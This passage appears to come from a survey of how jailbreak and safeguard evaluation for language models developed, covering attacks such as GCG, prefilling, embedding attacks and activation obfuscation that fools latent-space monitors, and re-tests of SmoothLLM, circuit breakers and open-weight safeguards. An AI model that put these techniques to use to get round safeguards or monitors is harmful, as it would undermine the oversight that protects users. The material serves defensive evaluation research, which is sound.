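Four years later, two of the people who had called automation impossible helped test whether AI agents could do the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 implementations of published image defenses, mostly in messy research code, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on these falls below half its accuracy on the originals. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so the team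 built an agent for this task.

The table combines the results from March 2025 with newer ones that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported in the July version of *AutoAdvExBench*.

| Agent | Simplified defenses broken | Real-world defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

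Many of the failures in the March tests had little to do with inventing attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real-world defenses running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. But when a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agents never found a correct fix, a step that had required ingenuity from human experts. Giving the agents the published attack on a defense did not help much either.

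A perfect score may also be impossible. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of Mądry's adversarially trained network from 87.14% on clean images to 44.04%, which is still just over half, so even that attack would not count as a success under the benchmark's rule.

By mid-2025, AI agents could break more than a third of these real-world defenses without a person designing each attack, but they were far from evaluating every defense comprehensively. Newer models would probably do better. Agents can also invent attack algorithms. Those in *Claudini* (2026) beat more than 30 existing ones, though on language models rather than image classifiers.

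## How was the advice rewritten for language models?

The 2019 guidance has one sentence on text, and many of its checks assume that an attacker can change an input a little at a time. Researchers who started testing jailbreak defenses in 2023 had to work out which advice still applied. Several groups published answers over the next three years. They kept most of the principles but disagreed about how much an attacker should know and how long to let the attacker search.

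### The first restatements

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests would still refuse when an attacker optimized the input. They ran two existing text attacks on Vicuna, an open chat model. Each attack could choose 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time, compared with up to 84% on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training.

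Carlini and colleagues also tested the same attacks on problems that had at least one solution, and the attacks usually failed to find any. Their failure against Vicuna therefore didn't show that the model was robust. The team concluded that an attack should pass a test like this before anyone relies on it to measure robustness. They also conjectured that a better text attack would break models like Vicuna.

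A month later, Zou and three co-authors published such an attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a random sample of them and keeps the best. The result is usually a string of gibberish that the attacker appends to a request.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested GCG against defenses borrowed from image research. They argued that a threat model for text should limit the attacker's computation and specify which parts of the system are hidden from the attacker. They also tried an adaptive attack on most of the defenses and measured how much the defenses harmed ordinary use.

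One defense was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model, so gibberish scores high, and the filter caught at least 99% of GCG's prompts. An attacker who knows about the filter can minimize a combined loss instead:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term is low when the model starts to give the answer the attacker wants, and the second is low when the attack string reads like ordinary text. With α at 0.1, the strings nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed a version that checks ten tokens at a time. With more weight on perplexity, the attack did worse than sending the harmful request alone.

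Jain and colleagues would have expected an image attack to satisfy both terms quickly. They left open whether filters work better on text or whether the text attacks were weak. The 2020 case studies support the second explanation, because a weighted sum of conflicting goals had already made one image defense look strong.

### A proof that covered the wrong attacker

Later in 2023, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, warned that the field was about to repeat the mistakes of image research. They called for simple shared benchmarks and for threat models that settle six points:

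- whether there is a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and whether the developer may tune it against the attack
- how much of the input the attacker controls
- whether the attacker can use images or audio as well as text
- whether the target is an exact output, a particular kind of behavior or anything harmful
- how many tokens the attacker may change
- whether the attacker works on the text itself or on the model's internal representation of it

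They advised leaving each limit as loose as is reasonable, since a defense that holds only under narrow limits is likely to fail when someone relaxes them.

Their example was a defense that Kumar and co-authors had published with a proof. The defense gives every possible piece of a prompt to a second model and refuses to answer if that model classifies any piece as harmful. The original request is still one of the pieces however much text an attacker appends, so the defense catches an attacked request at least as often as the second model classifies the request alone as harmful.

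The proof assumes that the prompt contains a recognizably harmful request. Schwinn and colleagues first removed the request and used only the optimized string, but the model was hard to attack that way. They then reworded the request in bland terms and optimized the string so that the model still began the harmful answer. The second model flagged neither the reworded request nor the string, and the whole process took less than a day.

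They showed one such case and did not have the defense's code, so this was not a full evaluation, but they described the certified claim as broken. The theorem still holds for the prompts it covers, but it does not protect against a user who can choose the wording. Sharma and Chen had also exceeded a defense's stated limit when they attacked Mądry's digit classifier. But a limit on pixel changes at least describes attacks that are hard to notice, whereas real users have no reason to keep the wording the defense expects.

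### Models whose weights anyone can change

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, studied an attacker with more power than any in the image literature. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on data of their choice. Two defenses, RepNoise and TAR, were supposed to keep a model safe even then. The re-testers kept to the original threat models and mostly changed details:

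- RepNoise's designers had fed the training data to the attack in a fixed order, so it gave the same result every time. With the order shuffled, the best of five runs made the model about as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three learning rates.
- TAR's designers had reported that two of three attacks recovered none of the hazardous biology knowledge that TAR suppresses, and that the third brought accuracy on a multiple-choice test to about 45%, where guessing gives 25%. Over five runs with different random seeds, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model.
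- An earlier version of TAR scored about 25% on that test before any attack. When the re-testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%.

They also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed, and found that the loss spiked in the first few training steps. Starting training more gently removed the spike and made the attack reliable. This is much like finding masked gradients in an image classifier and working around them.

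Qi and colleagues want designers to state which modifications a defense should withstand, search thoroughly for attacks within that set, and claim no robustness beyond it. They compare this to safes, which may be rated to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. TAR's paper reported good average results against 28 "adversaries", but in the biology tests 20 of these were the same attack on the same data with different settings.

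In 2026, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reported that attackers can get past these defenses without any training. Two methods that need little compute, one that removes a model's tendency to refuse and one that supplies the first words of its answer, raised attack success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. These methods fall outside what is claimed for defenses meant only to survive fine-tuning, but anyone who has the weights can use them.

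### Two position papers

Some researchers came to doubt that better testing alone would be enough. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the field had not solved even the "toy" problem of small changes to pixels. Language models add vague goals, unlimited inputs and commercial systems that change without notice. The group asks researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding. Work on real security problems can be useful even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly. For work meant to advance scientific understanding, the group recommends narrow problems with formal definitions.

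Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, 2025) make the second recommendation concrete. They want researchers to test one type of harm at a time and to choose targets that a program can check, such as whether the model outputs a slur. They also ask for open models, fixed versions and shared leaderboards. Benchmarks that combine several types of harm can mislead, because some count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it.

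The main objection, which they discuss, is that researchers who study simple problems can miss real weaknesses. For example, people discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense gets past many models, which automated attacks had not revealed. They also predicted that few outsiders would re-test language model defenses because of the cost. That was too pessimistic in at least one case, since Nasr and co-authors re-tested twelve defenses in 2025 and drew four lessons.

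### Guidance for deployed systems

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for companies that release models. A developer should state what the safeguards must prevent and by whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular re-assessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can include attempts by experts to break the safeguards, automated attacks, and tests on existing datasets. Outside parties should gather or review it. The 2019 checklist, which was written for defenses that stay the same once published, does not include scheduled re-assessments. In May 2025, the Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* added an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

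Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, took a different approach and built a standard test. MLCommons is an industry consortium that makes AI benchmarks. The team sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The main score is the Resilience Gap:

$$RG=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

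The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of answers that break no safety rule. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

The paired design distinguishes models that are unsafe even without an attack from models that become unsafe under attack. The attacks are fixed, so the results can be used to compare models but don't measure resistance to adaptive attacks. Each attack is a single text prompt, and the attacker is assumed not to see the weights, although the weights of all eight models are public.

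### A threat model with no epsilon

For images, the limit ε keeps the altered picture close enough to the original that the correct label stays the same. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, because the user writes the prompt and does not need to hide anything, and a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt looked like. Jain and colleagues note that the only limit on the input is the length the model can read, which is usually far more than an attack needs.

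Without a limit, deciding which attacks count is harder. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence. The output is harmful, but it tells the user nothing new. They also mention an argument that jailbreaks could be easier to defend against than attacks on classifiers, because a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, while a classifier must still recognize every class under attack.

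Carlini and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that an attacker's capabilities also differ between jailbreaks and prompt injection. A user attempting a jailbreak controls their own messages, but not the earlier conversation or the hidden markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. A third party attempting a prompt injection may face stricter limits on what their text can look like.

Success is often easier to define for the third party, because the model either forwarded the private mail or did not. But measuring this requires a realistic environment in which the model can use tools, and Rando and colleagues found in 2025 that few open models used tools well. Guidance specific to prompt injection came from Jia and co-authors in 2025 and from a 2026 protocol for testing agent defenses.

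The documents disagree most about how much the attacker should be assumed to know. Jain and colleagues call white-box robustness an "aspirational goal" and suggest concentrating on gray-box attackers, who cannot see key parts of the system such as the filter or the model's weights. Commercial systems keep these parts secret. They add that someone with the weights of an open model could train away its refusals and would not need a jailbreak prompt. Schwinn and colleagues, writing in 2025, return to Kerckhoffs' principle and prefer white-box tests, because they measure robustness most accurately and expose defenses that rely on secrecy.

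The argument about retraining holds for jailbreaks but not for prompt injection. If someone's email assistant runs on an open model, a third party can use the model's weights to prepare an attack but cannot retrain that person's copy. White-box tests are therefore realistic for prompt injection.

### Counting effort instead of distortion

Jain and colleagues propose replacing ε with a limit on the number of times the attacker can run the model. Their GCG attack optimized 20 tokens over 500 steps on two models and used 513,000 model evaluations, or 513 per step on each model. They estimate that text attacks like this take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. If a defense increases that computation another tenfold, some attackers will give up.

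This conflicts with the 2019 advice not to limit how long an attacker may search. On the older view, computers get faster and attacks improve, so a defense that relies on today's attacks needing a lot of computation may not last. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change" and listed proving a minimum amount of computation for an attack as an open problem. Under the 2019 guidance, limits on computation were acceptable only with a similar proof. Until such a proof exists, a compute budget is useful for comparing defenses under equal conditions but is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

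The number of attempts also matters. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed later. If a prompt works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting a prompt as successful if its chance of producing a harmful answer exceeds a chosen threshold, although they turned the randomness off in their own experiments.

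### Sanity checks that no longer work

According to the 2019 guidance, an attack with no limit on how much it can change the input must always succeed. This is true by definition for images, since an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Jailbreaks have no equivalent replacement, and a model that answered "no" to everything would have no jailbreaks. If an unlimited text attack fails, the search may have been poor, or the model may have no jailbreaks.

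The first explanation is common in practice. Schwinn and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automated attacks typically succeed well under 100% of the time, even against undefended models, and that unlimited attacks could not break models without considerable manual effort. They cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that reached nearly 100% success by combining human-written prompts with automated search.

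Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is also less useful as a test for masked gradients, because a token cannot change by a small amount, and its gradient is a poor guide to the effect of replacing it with another token. According to Rando and colleagues, as of early 2025 people who wrote prompts by hand still found worse failures than automated methods did. AI agents have since designed stronger attack algorithms, so the gap may have narrowed.

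If a human attacker outperforms a gradient attack, the gradient attack is still not the best white-box attack. But this result no longer suggests that the defense is the cause, because human attackers also outperform gradient attacks on undefended models. An evaluator could run both attacks on the undefended model as well. If the gradient attack does worse than the human only on the defended model, gradient masking is again a likely explanation.

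Raising the budget is also less informative on text. A larger ε gives an image attack more options for about the same compute, but each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings, and the attacker can still try only a fixed number of them. When Jain and colleagues added the perplexity penalty to GCG, strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens succeeded 34%, 52% and 32% of the time. If the limit is "at most 20 tokens", the true rate cannot be lower than for 10, so the attack missed solutions at 20. The check still detects a weak attack, but it does not show whether the defense interferes with the search or the search is too small.

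### Checks that still work

An adaptive attack should still do at least as well as an oblivious one. Jain and colleagues tested a defense that randomly splits tokens into smaller pieces. Their adaptive attack succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 52% for the original GCG string. Under the 2019 checklist, this result would suggest that the adaptive attack was poor and that 52% is the figure to use.

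Another warning sign in the MLCommons results is that three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. An attacker can always send the request unaltered, so the true worst case can't be safer than the baseline. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have misread the rewritten prompts or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks, among other explanations.

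Because the benchmark averages over attacks, it can also understate how often someone could succeed by trying every technique on each request. This is why the 2019 guidance recommends measuring success per example.

The best candidate to replace the unlimited attack is a test with a solution known in advance. Carlini and colleagues adapted the idea from Zimmermann's test for image defenses. They searched Wikipedia for text fragments that almost always lead GPT-2 to the same next word, as "Barack" leads to "Obama". They then tried up to a million token sequences in front of each fragment, until one made the model produce something rare, such as a closing bracket. That rare output became the target, so they already knew a sequence that produces it.

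| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

ARCA and GBDA are the two attacks that had failed on Vicuna. The targets are harmless, and the test covers only GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. But GPT-2 is easier to attack, so an attack that fails on it is unlikely to measure a safer model's robustness correctly.

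In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues proposed a version that needs no brute force. A researcher trains a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden input, then checks whether an attack can extract the key. Companies could build such models to imitate their safeguards without disclosing them.

### Attacks on embeddings

Inside a language model, each token becomes an embedding, a long list of numbers. These numbers can change by small amounts, so an attacker with the weights can skip the text and optimize them directly. If e is the embedded prompt, δ the change to it and y the start of the answer the attacker wants, each step is

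$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(F(e+\delta_t),y)\big)$$

F is the rest of the model and α is the step size. This is the PGD update, except that it lowers the loss toward a chosen target and has no projection, since nothing limits δ. (The 2023 paper has a plus sign where there should be a minus.) Schwinn and colleagues made Llama 2, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, produce the target opening every time, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. This 100% success rate somewhat overstates the harm, because some answers soon broke down into repetition.

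Embedding attacks can partly replace the older check that an attack succeeds when the size of the change is unlimited. An embedding attack with working gradients and no such limit should succeed, so if it fails on a defended model, the evaluator should look for a bug or masked gradients. Embedding attacks also include every text attack of the same length, because each text corresponds to one set of embeddings. A model that withstood every possible embedding attack would therefore withstand all those texts.

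A successful embedding attack doesn't prove that a text prompt would also work, because most embeddings correspond to no text. It also can't test a perplexity filter or a paraphraser, since both need text to examine. The attack requires the model's weights, and its results don't carry over to other models because their embeddings differ. Schwinn and colleagues (2025) treat such attacks mostly as a development tool.

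Images are a more realistic continuous input. Carlini and colleagues used PGD to alter images given to four open models that accept both pictures and text, and made all four produce the chosen toxic output every time. Any user who can upload a picture can carry out this attack. Images are the easiest input to attack in such a model, so defending only against text attacks leaves it vulnerable.

### From clean accuracy to usefulness

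Under the 2019 checklist, evaluators should report accuracy on unaltered inputs. A chat model has no single task to be accurate on, so evaluators instead measure how good its ordinary answers are and how often it wrongly refuses.

Jain and colleagues found that the perplexity filter rejected about 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% when it checked ten tokens at a time, which they considered too many for a filter used alone. Having another model paraphrase every prompt lowered the quality of answers by roughly 10% to 15%. Some of the models they trained to avoid harmful answers answered almost every prompt by repeating the same token.

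Fixing one flaw in a defense can also create another. The newer version of TAR no longer revealed hazardous knowledge when the question format changed, but Qi and colleagues found that it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Maple and colleagues warn that developers could raise a resilience score by training a model to reject anything that resembles a jailbreak, including benign requests. Because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe," they recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

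It has also become harder to tell whether an attack succeeded, because the result now depends on a judge, and judges make mistakes. Maple and colleagues found that judge models tended to label safe answers unsafe. Rando and colleagues warn that a strong attack may fool the judge as well as the target model, and so look like a failure.

### The checklist, item by item

The table gives a language model version of each of the 25 items from 2019. Some of the documents restate an item as advice, and others only apply it in their own experiments.

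| 2019 item | Form for language models | Who restated or applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not follow the list mindlessly | Do not assume that following the older practices is enough | Schwinn and colleagues, 2025 |
| State a precise threat model | Say who attacks, what they control and what they know | Carlini and colleagues, 2023; Schwinn and colleagues, 2023; AI Security Institute |
| Use adaptive attacks | Design the attack around the filter, paraphraser or training method | Jain and colleagues; Qi and colleagues |
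| Release code and models | Use open models and fixed versions | Schwinn and colleagues, 2025 |
| Report accuracy without attack | Report answer quality and wrongful refusals | Jain and colleagues; Rando and colleagues |
| Run basic sanity tests | Replace the unlimited attack with a planted solution | Carlini and colleagues, 2023 |
| Plot success against the budget | Count model evaluations instead of distortion | Jain and colleagues |
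| Verify that adaptive attacks do best | Unchanged | Jain and colleagues |
| Describe all attacks and settings | Include system prompt, chat format, random seeds and software | Schwinn and colleagues, 2023; Qi and colleagues |
| Use diverse attacks | Do not count one method with many settings as many attacks | Qi and colleagues |
| Try attacks that need no gradients | Include prompts written by people | Rando and colleagues; Schwinn and colleagues, 2025 |
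| Transfer examples from a similar model | Find out whether adaptive attacks built on open models work on hidden ones | Jain and colleagues |
| Average over randomness | Measure how often a prompt works, and repeat attacks with new seeds | Carlini and colleagues, 2023; Qi and colleagues |
| Approximate parts without usable gradients | Attack in two stages, first the model and then the paraphraser | Jain and colleagues |
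| Check that attacks have converged | Check that more computation gives better results | Schwinn and colleagues, 2025 |
| Investigate attack settings | Vary learning rates, schedules and training software | Qi and colleagues |
| Compare with earlier work | Use shared benchmarks and leaderboards | Schwinn and colleagues, 2025; Maple and colleagues |
| Test general-purpose defenses more broadly | Loosen the limits on wording, length and type of input | Schwinn and colleagues, 2023 |
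| Look for a provable guarantee | Check whether real attackers satisfy the proof's assumptions | Schwinn and colleagues, 2023 |
| Attack with random noise | Try random token sequences | Carlini and colleagues, 2023 |
| Run targeted and untargeted attacks | Specify an exact output, a behavior or any harmful output | Schwinn and colleagues, 2023 |
| Remove parts of the defense and attack again | Test safeguards separately as well as together | AI Security Institute |
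| Validate new attacks on weak models | Try them on problems with a known solution | Carlini and colleagues, 2023; Schwinn and colleagues, 2025 |
| Consider data other than images | Consider inputs other than text, including images | Carlini and colleagues, 2023; Schwinn and colleagues, 2023 |
| Report success per example | Report the worst result for each case, not the average over attacks | Qi and colleagues, who criticize averaging |

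## How were jailbreak defenses tested, and what did re-testing find?

Some designers of jailbreak defenses tried to follow the advice about adaptive attacks. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, called an adaptive attack the "gold standard" of evaluation and cited the 2020 case studies. Their defense scrambles several copies of each prompt before the model answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrained the model so that its harmful answers become incoherent. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built RTV, a detector that monitors the model's internal activity. The table shows how each team tested its own defense.

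| Question | SmoothLLM | Circuit breakers | RTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the attacker do? | Write any prompt, though the mathematical guarantee covers only fragile suffixes | Seek harmful content in a single turn, even by changing embeddings or activations | Add a suffix, with full knowledge of the model and the detector |
| Did the adaptive attack target the whole defense? | No, it targeted a stand-in | The strongest attacks ran on the retrained model itself | Yes |
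| Did the team tune the attack? | It tried two designs, and only one worked | It describes no tuning of the embedding attack | It tried five weights for one part of the objective |
| What budget did it report? | About 256,000 queries per suffix | 1,000 steps for an image attack, no step count for the embedding attack | 600 steps per prompt |

### What SmoothLLM's adaptive test covered

The gibberish suffixes that GCG produces are fragile. Robey and colleagues found that randomly changing a small share of the characters in a suffix often cut its success rate more than tenfold. SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of a prompt, changes a percentage q of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns an answer from the majority side. If each copy has a probability α of getting a safe answer, and a tie counts as safe,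 the chance that the system gives a safe answer is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this is 99.4% when α is 0.8 but only 15% when α is 0.3, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of α. The paper calculates α by assuming that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its suffix change. A prompt in ordinary English may not behave that way, since it usually still makes sense with a few typos.

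The results fit this explanation. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 58% to 1%, but reduced PAIR's only from 82% to 47%. PAIR uses one language model to keep rewriting a request in natural language until another model answers it.

The adaptive test covered only GCG, which needs gradients. SmoothLLM's random changes and majority vote have none. Robey and colleagues first tried averaging the gradient over the scrambled copies, but changing characters also changes the number of tokens in a prompt, so the gradients differed in size. They then built a stand-in for SmoothLLM that scrambles tokens instead of characters, optimized suffixes against it, and tried those suffixes on the real defense. The suffixes did no better than ones made for an undefended model, and Robey and colleagues concluded that SmoothLLM resists adaptive GCG attacks.

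Under the 2019 checklist, the same result is a warning sign that the adaptive attack has gone wrong. The stand-in also scrambles only the suffix, while SmoothLLM scrambles the whole prompt. An attacker could skip gradients and score each candidate by how often its scrambled copies produce the answer the attacker wants. PAIR, which did best against the defense, would also have been a natural attack to adapt.

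For its main results, the SmoothLLM team tried several values for the number of copies (N) and the percentage of characters changed (q), then reported the combination that worked best. Someone running SmoothLLM has to choose both before knowing which attack will come. Stronger settings also hurt performance on ordinary tasks more. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

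### When an adaptive attack becomes a static one

In April 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Croce had also co-designed AutoAttack, and the paper uses the 2020 case studies' definition of an adaptive attack. One of its methods makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that make the wanted answer more likely, so it needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. Derya and Sunar report that simple attacks got past models from the Llama, Claude and GPT families, and they treat this as evidence that non-adaptive tests overestimate robustness.

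Other researchers soon added the method to their collections of standard attacks. The June 2024 revision of *SmoothLLM* reports that the defense reduces the attack's success rate to nearly zero. This result is useful, but the attack was tailored only to its original target models. It is oblivious when used unchanged against a defense its inventors did not have in mind.

### How circuit breakers work

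Andriushchenko also co-wrote the circuit breakers paper with nine others, three of whom had helped invent GCG. The group wanted a defense that did not depend on anticipating particular attacks.

As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model about to give harmful instructions has similar representations whatever prompt led it there. They retrained the model to change those representations and leave the rest alone, a method they call representation rerouting. The training minimizes

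$$L=c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r(x_s),r'(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert r(x_r)-r'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Here r is the original model's representation and r′ the retrained model's. The first term measures how closely the two representations of harmful texts, x_s, point in the same direction. If the original is (3, 4), the term is 1 when the new one is also (3, 4) and 0 when it is (4, −3), which is at a right angle to the original. The ReLU function replaces negative values with 0, so turning the new representation past a right angle doesn't reduce the term further. The second term penalizes any change in the representations of ordinary conversations and refusals, x_r. The first term's weight, c_s, starts high and falls during training, while the second term's weight, c_r, rises from zero.

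Training took 20 minutes on a single processor. When the retrained model starts a harmful answer, its altered representations tend to make the rest of the text incoherent.

The argument that this works against any attack is incomplete, because training covers only the representations that the chosen examples produce, and an attacker may find others that lead to the same answer. The paper's own experiments also suggest this, since when the team trained on one category of harm and tested on another, robustness depended largely on how similar the two were.

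### What Zou and colleagues tested and claimed

Zou and colleagues ran nine attacks on two open models, using harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The attacks included GCG, PAIR, and prefilling, which supplies the first words of the model's answer. Two others worked directly on the model's embeddings or its internal representations. The average success rate across the nine attacks and the unaltered requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral. Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%, but Llama 3 refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

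The paper described the method as "highly robust against adversarial attacks" and potentially a major step forward. It also reported that every attack on Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with related techniques, failed except the one on embeddings, which succeeded 7.9% of the time. The paper limited these claims to harmful content and single-turn conversations.

This test was much harder than SmoothLLM's because it included attackers with full access to the retrained model. But the team had chosen the defense's settings using a static attack set, and one result should have raised doubts. The embedding attack could change the embeddings it added without limit, yet it succeeded on only 9.6% of requests against Llama 3 with circuit breakers. It succeeded on 80.4% against the same model without them, so it failed on about one request in five even without the added defense.

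### Three changes to the embedding attack

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, noticed that the low figure conflicted with earlier findings about unlimited attacks. In July 2024, a month after the original paper, they re-ran its embedding attack using that paper's code and models. They changed the optimizer, the starting point and the number of outputs judged per request, but did not tune any of them.

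| Embedding attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 outputs judged per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes required no extra computation, yet they multiplied the success rate by about 3.6 on Mistral and 5.4 on Llama 3. They give the fairest comparison with the original figures.

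The last row also uses a different measure of success. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, point out that some papers average over all attempts, while others count a request as broken if any attempt works. If 2 of every 20 outputs are harmful for each request, the first method gives a success rate of 10% and the second gives 100%. Under the second method, repeating a request can raise the rate substantially without any attack. When Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna up to 80 times instead of 5, the share that succeeded at least once rose from 58% to 98%. On Llama 3, it rose only from 16% to 27%.

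Counting the best of 20 outputs is realistic, but it magnifies the effect of the judge's false positives. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of safe outputs would report at least one success for 64% of requests even if every output were safe. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 outputs by hand and found one false positive, on a request for which several other outputs were harmful. Among 20 outputs the judge labeled safe, three were harmful, so they concluded that the judge was probably not inflating the result.

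The new attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. Its success refutes the claim that circuit breakers are robust to embedding attacks, but it does not show that they are useless or worse than the alternatives. Both teams say embedding attacks are unrealistically strong for a company's private model, though anyone who downloads an open model can use them. The re-test did not change the figures for text attacks.

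### People against defended models

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced human attackers to test circuit breakers against text attacks. Most had tested at least three leading models before release. They used an ordinary chat window, with no access to the model's weights or probabilities, and could continue a conversation over several turns. Up to three people worked independently on each harmful request, for at most 30 minutes each. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both classified the answer as harmful.

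Li and colleagues tested four defended versions of Llama 3 on 240 HarmBench requests. Two were by Zou and colleagues. The others were LAT, which trains a model against altered internal representations, and DERTA, which trains it through its written answers. The study compared human attackers with six automated single-turn attacks, counting a request as broken by automation if any of the six succeeded.

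| Defense | People, multi-turn | Six automated attacks combined | Best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Cygnet's weights were not public, so its success rates for automated attacks come from its designers' paper. By those figures it was the most robust of the four defenses, but people broke it more often than they broke plain circuit breakers. Automated attack success rates therefore did not reliably show even which defense was better.

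Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the columns because the automated attacks ran with default settings, and nobody adapted them to the defenses. The human attackers also had two advantages, human judgment and several turns, and the study cannot separate their effects. Zou and colleagues had made no claim about longer conversations, so this does not strictly count as a break of circuit breakers, but their threat model left out the way people normally use a chatbot. Nasr and co-authors attacked circuit breakers again in October 2025, along with a defense called RPO.

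The human attackers also tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from a model trained with RMU, a method meant to make it forget such knowledge. They succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the automated attacks combined. This took much more effort, with no time limit on each question and 240 hours spent in total. Li and colleagues suspect that people with expertise in biology would have done better.

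The team released 537 successful jailbreak conversations containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive material. Designers can use them to test whether a new defense stops these conversations, but the published set is static, so it doesn't include attacks adapted to that defense.

### Defenses that monitor activations

A defense can monitor a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce, and stop the answer when they look harmful, instead of retraining the model. Zou and colleagues also tried this, and their better monitor, a small neural network, reduced the average attack success rate on Llama 3 from 32.6% to 6.8% across five tests. Circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. They acknowledged that this was a weaker test of the monitor, because the attacker did not know about it or optimize against it.

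In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and co-authors studied the attacker who does know. Their attack optimizes for both a harmful answer and activations that look harmless. Derya and Sunar report that it defeated leading latent-space defenses, including ones that measure how unusual the activations are across thousands of dimensions. Measuring more dimensions therefore doesn't necessarily make a monitor harder to fool. The attack needs direct access to the model's embeddings, so it threatens open models more than a chat service.

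### JBShield

JBShield, a detector presented at a leading security conference in 2025, looks for two signals in the activations. One is typical of harmful requests and the other of jailbreak prompts. It scores each by how closely the prompt's activations line up with a stored direction, and flags the prompt only if

$$s_{\text{toxic}}\ge T_{\text{toxic}}\quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{jailbreak}}\ge T_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

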